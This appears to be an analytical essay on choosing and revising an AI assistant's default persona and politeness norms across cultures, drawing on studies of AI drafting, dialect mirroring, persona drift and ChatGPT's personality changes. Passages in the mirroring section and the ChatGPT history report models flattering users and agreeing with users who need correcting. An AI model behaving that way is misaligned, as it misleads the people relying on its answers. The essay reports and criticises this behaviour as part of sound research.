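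A default can also spread through the text that people send to each other. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, asking for leave at short notice, disagreeing with a plan and turning down a project. Each person wrote one email unaided, one by editing a direct AI draft and one by editing an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as hedges and apologies, per 100 words.

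| Change from the unaided email, in markers per 100 words | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups moved much further when the draft clashed with their usual style. But part of this result is close to arithmetic, because people who keep most of a draft shift further the more it differs from how they usually write. The researchers picked the drafts for maximum contrast, and on average over 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Suppose someone normally uses 5 markers per 100 words and takes 90% of an email from a draft that has 10. The email will have about 9.5, a shift of 4.5. If the draft has 5.5 instead, the shift is 0.45.

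People relied on drafts that clashed with their norms almost as much as on drafts that fitted. Draft text made up 87% of the Japanese participants' emails when the draft clashed and 90% when it fitted. For Americans, the figures were 94% and 95%. But nobody sent these emails, and people might edit more when writing to a real boss. The analysis also left out people who hadn't asked for both drafts, including about a third of the Americans.

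Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found a similar effect with drafts that nobody had selected for contrast. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, about half of them with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For emails asking a boss for leave, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above the 55% it would get by always guessing the larger group.

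Suggestions also made texts more alike within each country, so part of the effect is not specific to either culture. But Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing more than American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing. When Indians wrote about food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Descriptions of Diwali written with suggestions tended to mention sweets and family gatherings but leave out worship. The samples were small, and the model dates from 2024, so the size of the effect is uncertain and may have changed.

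Both experiments concern drafts, and an assistant can write drafts in a different style from the one it uses to talk with its user. The experiments are therefore a strong argument against using one drafting style worldwide, but a weak argument against using one conversational persona. A developer could keep one persona for conversation and have the assistant match drafts to the user's earlier emails, or ask the user who will read them.

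### Locale defaults

Locale defaults work best for conventions that nearly everyone in a place shares, such as how to address a stranger. They can also suit a country where a proper survey finds a clear difference. The survey needn't be large. With the illustrative figures, setting each country's default to the mean from 50 randomly chosen people gives an average squared mismatch of about 3.67, close to the best possible 3.6.

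Guessing works much less well, and locale defaults do worse than one world default if the developer's estimates of what each country wants are typically off by more than 0.63 points. Models may be a poor source of these estimates. Eriksson and colleagues compared the four models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Their estimates of which societies were stricter were also poor, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The estimates were better for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviour such as talking. Asking in the local language helped only modestly, and no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

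If a model's estimates of preferred directness were equally poor, with a correlation of 0.3, using them as well as possible would remove only 9% of the variance between countries and reduce the mismatch from 4.0 to about 3.96. Asking ten random people in each country would do as well. This is only a rough guide, because most of the survey participants were students and the survey measured norms about behaviour rather than what people want from an assistant.

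Even an accurate average misdescribes many people. Sakai and colleagues asked participants which of the two drafts felt more natural. Among the Japanese participants, 49% chose the indirect draft, 19% chose the direct one, and most of the rest said both or neither. Among the Americans, 30% chose the direct draft, 22% chose the indirect one, and 40% found both equally natural. Neither group had a majority for the draft that supposedly matched its culture. Kirk and colleagues list assumptions based on geography or demographics among the risks of personalisation, because such assumptions sort people into categories without their consent.

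Migrants can end up worse off with country defaults than with one world default. In the example, a user who has one country's tastes but gets another country's default has an expected squared mismatch of 4.4, compared with 4.0 under the world default. The average across all users still improves unless about half of them get the wrong country's default, so a developer who looks only at averages will miss this harm. A Polish nurse in Munich who writes to the assistant in German may mainly want sentences she can't misunderstand, because she is reading in a second language, and may not want either a German or a Polish manner.

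Basing the default on language instead of location is less presumptuous, because the user chose the language. Defaults already vary with language to some extent. In the drafts that Sakai and colleagues generated, requests in Japanese produced 10.5 markers per 100 words and requests in English produced 7.8. But the choice of model made about as much difference. Averages ranged from 7.3 for GPT-5.5 to 10.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

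### Adapting to the task

Adapting to the task requires no information about the user, and it probably reduces the mismatch more than adapting to country does. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and Fu, 2026), 26 people planned a trip, chose a phone and checked a claim about a detox diet. They used three versions of the same model, one energetic and sociable, one methodical and one neutral. People trusted different versions, and were willing to delegate to different versions, depending on the task. No version did best overall, and participants strongly favoured being able to choose a style or having the assistant adapt.

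The experiment had only 78 conversations spread over nine combinations of task and style, far too few to show which style suits which task, and its participants were mostly young men who worked in or studied computing. Its results still fit OpenAI's account of its own user research and the finding that varying tone by task harmed small models' honesty less than uniform warmth did. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember people's preferences, allows for one person wanting different tones at work and in private life.

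The weakness of this design is unpredictability. A request for a spreadsheet to divide a couple's savings could be routine bookkeeping or part of a painful separation. With the illustrative figures, an assistant that mistakes one task for another has an expected squared mismatch of 5.2, which is larger than the mismatch from misreading the country. When it can't tell which task it has, it should use an intermediate manner. It should also avoid switching abruptly during a conversation, since a user who has been getting sympathy may take sudden briskness as a rebuke. Publishing the manner intended for each kind of task would let people check whether a change of tone was deliberate.

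### Adapting to how the user writes

A user's own words are better evidence about that user than a national average, so this design would serve the nurse in Munich as an individual, starting with her first message. Some of this adaptation happens unplanned, because models tend to pick up the style of the text in front of them. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found this for models continuing existing dialogues.

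But people don't always want to be answered in the manner they write in, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly the two are correlated. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, this design would reduce the mismatch only to 3.64, about the same as locale defaults.

Mirroring can also favour some users over others. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots the same requests in several varieties of English and scored the replies from 0, where the user's variety made no difference, to 1, where the replies differed as much as the requests did. Five widely used chatbots scored 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling but no more than 0.01 for African American English. Prestige doesn't fully explain this gap, since Nigerian Pidgin scored 0.12 to 0.50.

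Training a model to match its users' dialect can make it use too much dialect. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 60,000 extra examples that always rewarded dialect, it began using dialect with people who had written in Standard English. In Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, it used up to nine times as many dialect features as the user had. Examples that also penalised overuse largely avoided the problem. Even then, a user may take imitation as mockery, and Kou and colleagues say that speakers of a dialect should decide whether a model should use it.

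According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), models infer who a user is from implicit cues without being asked, and stereotypes influence what they infer. An assistant that seems to be adapting to a person's writing may instead be applying a stereotype about their group. That would bring back the problem with locale defaults in a form that is harder to see.

The most serious failure is mirroring that turns into flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with users who needed correcting. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long neutral text slightly lowered it. The experiment varied what the model knew about the user, not how the user wrote,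 but both problems probably have a similar remedy. A separate program could reduce the user's messages to a few settings, such as "short" and "informal", and pass only those to the model that answers. The developer would have to test whether that works.

Finally, mirroring might confine people to one style. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, found that AI agents given a user's profile preserved more of what distinguished that person from others than generic agents did, but picked from a narrower range of topics. The study covered choices such as films and Facebook pages, so the parallel with tone is loose. A spiral in which user and assistant copy each other is less of a concern. In their short map-reading task, Derner and colleagues found no clear sign that users took on the chatbot's style, though they left longer conversations to future work.

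### A combination to start from

On this evidence, the best starting point is one worldwide policy that sets the assistant's manner for each kind of task, with native speakers writing the version for each language. The assistant can follow simple cues about length and formality in the user's messages, but it shouldn't infer the user's nationality and act on it.

A language should get a separate default persona only if its speakers would choose a different one. The developer can check this by counting the vote separately for each language. If the same persona wins everywhere, separate defaults would add little. If Korean speakers prefer another persona by more than the margin of error, and still do after several weeks of use, it should be their default. The settings should offer both personas to everyone.

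### Whether politeness is a taste or an obligation

Norms about emoji or small talk are just preferences, and the discussion so far has treated all politeness norms that way. But people take some breaches as contempt. For example, a shop assistant who addresses an elderly customer in German as *du* instead of *Sie* can insult them, whatever the speaker meant. The convention is arbitrary, since German could have had only one word for "you", but people use *Sie* to show respect to strangers, so they can take its absence as disrespect.

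A sensible view is that people everywhere are owed respect, and that local convention determines much of how to show it. The developer who chose an assistant's words is capable of respect or contempt, though the assistant itself may not be.

Cultural norms shouldn't get extra votes. If Japanese speakers like formal verb forms, their rankings already reflect that, and adding weight for "Japanese culture" would count the same preference twice. A norm deserves separate attention where a vote misses something, such as how badly a breach offends. Suppose 55 of 100 people would enjoy a casual form of address slightly more, gaining 1 point each, and the other 45 would find it insulting, losing 5 points each. The casual form would win the vote 55 to 45 but produce a net loss of 170 points.

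Too much formality often does less harm than too little, because it only sounds stiff. Sakai and colleagues similarly suggest that too little softening in an email to a Japanese boss can cause offence, while too much in an email to an American boss does little harm. Where a language forces a choice between respectful and familiar forms, the default should therefore lean towards the respectful one, and users should be able to switch with a single request.

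People who have no vote on the default also matter, so norms deserve more weight in text that the assistant writes for others to read. A user who finds the assistant too familiar can object or forgive it, but if it drafts a rude letter to a landlord, the landlord takes offence and the tenant suffers for it.

### Deference by rank and gender

Many politeness norms require people to defer to their superiors, as with the honorifics and frequent apologies that Tenzer and colleagues describe in Japanese offices. An assistant is outside that hierarchy and has no reason to adopt it. It should be as courteous to a cleaner as to a company director, even if it knows their jobs.

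Drafting is different, because an employee who writes to a Japanese director without honorifics may suffer for it at work. The assistant should know the convention and follow it unless the writer wants something plainer. Even if the developer dislikes the hierarchy, using employees' emails to campaign against it would risk the employees' careers for the developer's principles.

The rule for gender should be stricter than the rule for rank: the assistant shouldn't vary deference by gender unless the writer asks. Some people expect women to soften requests more than men do. If an assistant sees a woman's name and adds two apologies, it imposes that expectation on a writer who may reject it. It also gives the reader one more apologetic email from a woman, and Sakai and colleagues warn that emails written with AI can gradually change what recipients expect. Rank belongs to a role, which people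 can leave and which applies to men and women alike. The rule for gender doesn't cover grammatical choices that don't express deference, such as choosing between the Hebrew words for "you" used for a man and for a woman.

To some extent, this rule imposes the developer's values on societies that disagree. But anyone can still ask for a more deferential draft, whereas an automatic adjustment would affect women who never learn that it happened.

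### Keeping a softened "no" honest

Indirect wording is honest if the reader understands what the writer means. A Japanese employee who doubts a deadline can honestly say it "is possible" to a Japanese colleague who hears the doubt, but the same words mislead an American who hears a yes. Tenzer and colleagues note that such misunderstandings can delay projects and make people seem rude or dishonest.

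An assistant can't rely on hints as much as a colleague can. It shares no history with a new user, can't see when the user looks puzzled, and often doesn't know whether the user is reading in a second language. It should therefore be more explicit than a polite person in the same culture.

An assistant can write clearly and still keep much of its politeness. Some of the politeness markers that Sakai and colleagues counted, such as hedges and unclear refusals, can obscure a message, but apologies, thanks and polite request forms leave it intact. In the unaided emails, the difference between Japanese and American writers seemed to come mainly from polite request forms, apologies and intensifiers such as "sincerely". An assistant could reproduce much of that difference without making anything harder to understand.

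In the indirect draft for turning down a project, the employee apologises, says that taking on the work would be difficult, and asks the boss to consider giving it to someone else. Without that last request, an American boss might have thought "difficult" meant the employee wanted a later deadline.

Hedges need particular care because they can express uncertainty as well as politeness. If the assistant says "may" whenever it wants to be polite, users can't tell when it is unsure. A user who reads that a mole "may be worth showing to a doctor" needs to know whether the assistant is unsure of the medical need or only being polite. The default should keep words such as "may" and "possibly" for real uncertainty and be polite in other ways.

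A developer can test this by asking readers what they understood. It could show a plain refusal and a softened one to 100 people in each language, including second-language readers, and ask whether the assistant said yes or no. If 97 understand the plain version but only 78 understand the softened one, the softened version has misled 19 more people, and the developer should reword it even if readers found it polite.

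## Testing the chosen default and revising it

Suppose users have voted for a plain, courteous persona and the developer has trained a model to have it. Before release, the developer should check that the model behaves that way and that no group of users ends up much worse off. After release, the developer has to watch for signs that it chose badly and decide how readily to change a default that people are used to.

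### Whether the persona holds outside ordinary chat

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested three small open models that other researchers had trained to have personas such as sarcastic, remorseful or loving. A classifier trained to recognise these personas from chat answers scored 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When the same models worked as agents, using tools to complete a task and send an email, the classifier scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on the text of the emails. Guessing would have scored about 0.09. In a follow-up, most of the drop seemed to come from the agent set-up and some from the email format.

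The classifier was trained only on chat answers, so part of the drop may come from its errors on unfamiliar text. A weaker persona in an email can also be good, since few people want a sarcastic assistant to write sarcastically to their clients. The developer should therefore decide before testing where the persona should apply.

The default persona needs a separate test in each language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), eight models answered 600 questions about colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. In one condition, a model answered in a language such as Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, it answered in English "as a native Korean speaker". The persona answers were generally more direct and used friendlier words, but their advice was less concrete and paid less attention to feelings. They also favoured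 confrontation more often when the models had to choose a course of action. A developer who asks the model to answer in English as a Korean speaker is therefore not testing how it behaves in Korean. The study's comparison also misses Korean verb endings and the German choice between *du* and *Sie*, which are lost in translation into English, so native speakers have to read the original answers.

The persona may also drift in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the conversation grows. An early study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). But in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) found that assigned personas became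 more consistent with additional context and with more structured tasks.

How well a model keeps to its default persona also depends on the subject of the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and found a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracks how close they are to their default persona. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to it, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the default. If that holds for newer models, a persona will look stable on the tasks that are easiest to test but slip when a user is upset, which is when its manner matters most.

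*ContextEcho* (2026) offers a good way to test for drift. Ding, Yu and colleagues copied a long coding session at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. Of the 23 models tested, 17 moved at least 0.30 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. Across a larger set of sessions, the shift appeared early and didn't build up. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 moved by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly moved, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

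These scores depend heavily on which model does the judging. Across 57 sessions, the scores from five judge models differed even on whether the average shift was up or down. The questions mostly measured whether a model expresses preferences of its own, not how warm or direct it is. But the method would work for any trait. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model, although a reminder that didn't mention the persona repaired formatting errors just as well.

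A developer could combine these checks in one test. Ten languages, six kinds of task and three points in a conversation (the first, tenth and fiftieth answers) make 180 combinations. With 20 requests for each, native speakers would read 3,600 answers and pick which of the four personas on the ballot each answer fits best. Readers who guessed would be right 25% of the time. If readers recognise the winning persona in 85% of first answers in English but only 45% of fiftieth answers in Korean, Korean speakers aren't getting the persona that won.

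### A floor for every group

Even a persona that stays consistent everywhere can suit some people badly. Suppose satisfaction with the old default averages 70 out of 100. Under the new one, 90% of users rise to 74 and 10% fall to 55. The average rises to 72.1 (0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × 55). A developer who looks only at the average will report an improvement, even though one user in ten has lost 15 points.

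To prevent this, the developer can set a floor for each group before seeing any results. With a relative floor, for example, no group's average may fall more than 3 points below its score under the old default. With an absolute floor, no group may score below, for example, 60. It makes sense to use both, because a group stuck at 50 passes the relative test, and a group that drops from 85 to 62 passes the absolute one.

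The developer also has to name the groups before the test, or it could leave out one whose results are inconvenient. Obvious candidates are speakers of each language, people who read in a second language, people who use screen readers, and people who have never opened the settings.

Small samples will cause false alarms. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 100 people from each group try the old persona and another 100 try the new one. Even if both personas have the same true average score in a group, the new one will appear to score more than 3 points lower about one time in seven. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96%. With 550 people per group for each persona, it is about 12%. If a group's score falls below the floor, the developer should therefore test new participants from that group before canceling a launch. A real drop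 of 15 points will almost always show up, even with 100 people per group for each persona.

If the drop is real, the developer can correct the wording in that language, give the group a separate default, or go back to the runner-up. A relative floor favours the status quo because any one group can block a change. Applying it when a developer removes flattery would also be a mistake, because people rate flattering assistants highly and their satisfaction may well fall. Satisfaction floors should apply to matters of taste and shouldn't protect a default that fails the fixed requirements.

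### What to watch after release

After releasing the new default, the developer can see which users switch away from it, keep repeating style instructions, complain or leave. Each of these signals can make the default look better or worse than it is.

| Sign | Why it may look bad under a good default | Why it may look good under a bad default |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to another persona | A news story has told people about the menu | People don't know about the menu or can't use it |
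| Repeated requests such as "shorter, please" | The request suits one task, not the person's general taste | People have given up asking |
| Complaints | People miss the old persona, or a forum has organised | Unhappy users rarely write in |
| People leaving | A rival has cut its price or released a better model | An employer or school chose the assistant |

Comparing several signs of dissatisfaction across user groups helps, because one sign alone can mislead. Suppose 6% of English speakers switch away from the default but only 2% of Spanish speakers do, while Spanish speakers ask for shorter answers in 12% of conversations and English speakers in 4%. Many Spanish speakers probably find the answers too long but haven't found the setting to switch, so their lower switching rate doesn't show that the default suits them better. A short paid survey of randomly chosen Spanish speakers could confirm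 this explanation.

The developer can also leave a random 2% of existing users on the old persona for three months, and tell them so. If 3% of users leave under each persona, the new one probably isn't driving people away, even if forum posts suggest otherwise.

### ChatGPT's default since August 2025

The reaction to GPT-5 shows how hard these signs are to read from outside. OpenAI launched the model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and cut off access to earlier models. The Guardian reported that enthusiasts found it less chatty and less warm, and that one compared the change to someone moving all the furniture in your house. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users were upset because a workflow had broken, while others missed a persona they had grown fond of. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, which covers English and Chinese posts, reports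 that many users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Others called it mechanical or condescending.

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours of removing it. FeedBagel's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that some of these customers had said they needed more time to transition.

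OpenAI also confirmed that it was making GPT-5 warmer because of feedback that it felt too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement gave no figures. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before.

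OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's default manner. GPT-5.1 made it warmer in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 made it more professional in December. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, four months after its launch, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The May update used fewer emoji, and in October OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on some plans.

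The reports of swearing are much weaker evidence. In August 2026, a journalist wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that ChatGPT had used the f-word, unprompted, while discussing a television series. Colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a search found two Reddit threads. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a change that would explain this. The journalist had already written "God damn" in the chat, so the model may have been matching a casual user rather than showing a new default. The developer could test this by running the same polite and casual requests on the old and new versions and counting the swear words, but a handful of reports can't settle it.

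OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner at least six times in under 15 months, counting GPT-5. Outsiders don't know what share of users preferred each version, so they can't tell whether the later ones were improvements.

### What a change costs people who had adapted

Users learn how much to discount an assistant's praise and write instructions to correct its faults, so changing the persona can disrupt what already works for them, even if new users would prefer the change. Some users also become attached to the persona itself.

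The best evidence on attachment comes from a *Nature Human Behaviour* study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update abruptly removed erotic role play in February 2023, and ChatGPT's was the move to GPT-5 in August 2025.

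| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common on both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

These percentages count posts, not users, and people who liked an update had less reason to post. The researchers analysed the words in the posts and did not clinically assess anyone. De Freitas also expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. The study therefore shows that some people suffered, but not how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did.

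*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots but that the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a behavioural addiction. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the mourners were addicts, but a developer can take their distress seriously without settling that question.

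Part of the anger seems to come from having no choice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts protesting against the loss of GPT-4o. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Both groups expressed grief about equally often. The sample was small, but the results suggest that letting people keep the old persona for a while would address the complaint about having no choice, and that explaining the change better would do little for people who miss the old one.

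### When to change it anyway

A bad default is still worth replacing. Existing users have to adjust to the new persona only once, whereas a bad default keeps annoying them and is also given to every newcomer. Suppose a new persona gives each user 1 more point of satisfaction a month than the old one, but each existing user loses 6 points while getting used to it. The gains make up for that loss after six months. Across all users, this happens sooner if many newcomers join, because they have nothing to unlearn. But if the developer changes the persona again after three months, existing users are still 3 points behind and have to adjust again. Frequent small corrections can therefore leave regular users worse off than if the developer had kept either persona, even when each correction is sensible by itself.

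A developer could therefore change the default for reasons of taste at most once a year, after a new vote each time, but change it sooner if it causes harm. When a default flatters or misleads people, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025, the developer should withdraw it immediately.

People need time to adjust when a default changes for reasons of taste. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), but Dataconomy reports that people who liked GPT-4o got only about two weeks' notice. Organisations are better off because they can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. People who use the free version also have to adapt, and they need notice just as much.

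Advance notice doesn't prevent grief. At least two Chinese platforms removed user-made companions on 15 July 2026, when new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") (姜, 2026), a graduate student describes seeing the announcement on 3 July and trying to save her companion. The platform let people take screenshots or move selected chats to another app, but she couldn't transfer hers because someone else had created the character. These users lost a partner of sorts, so most people would probably find a change of default tone much easier.

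*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?* summarises a paper that recommends advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable copies of past chats and a review of psychological effects before major updates. The paper relies mainly on English-language Reddit posts, so these precautions are reasonable but untested.

Keeping the old persona as a preset is the most useful available measure. This is easy if the persona is a set of written instructions. It is harder if the manner came from training a particular model, as GPT-4o's did, because running an old model takes computing capacity and the model may lack later safety fixes. The developer can try to reproduce the manner on the new model and run a blind test with people who know the old persona. If they can pick out the imitation only about half the time, the preset is good enough, but if they pick it out 90% of the time, the developer shouldn't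 offer it under the old name.

New users can then get the new default immediately. Existing users can see both personas answer one of their own requests and choose between them, with at least six months to change their minds. Those who don't choose should keep the old persona until a published date and then move to the new one, since otherwise they would stay with an outdated default for years.

### What to publish

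Developers already tell users about some changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give dates for features as small as switching between accounts. But labs also make small changes to a model's personality that public evaluations often don't reveal, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. A line in the release notes saying that a model is "warmer" doesn't let anyone judge the choice either. For that, outsiders need:

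- the fixed requirements, with the reasons for them and any persona the developer vetoed
- whom the developer asked, how it chose them and how much each group's answers counted
- the full slate and the voting rule, with proof that the developer fixed both before the vote
- anonymous rankings and ratings, so that anyone can recount them under another rule
- the winning persona's full description, with sample answers in every language
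- test results for each language, task and conversation length, including the failures
- each group's score before and after the change, beside the floor set for it
- switching rates by group, updated every few months
- a dated record of every later change to the persona, with the old and new wording side by side

The developer should merge or withhold figures for very small groups, because a table showing how four screen-reader users in one country voted could identify them. The developer should also let outside researchers run its test requests on the released model, so they can check for themselves whether it has the persona people voted for.
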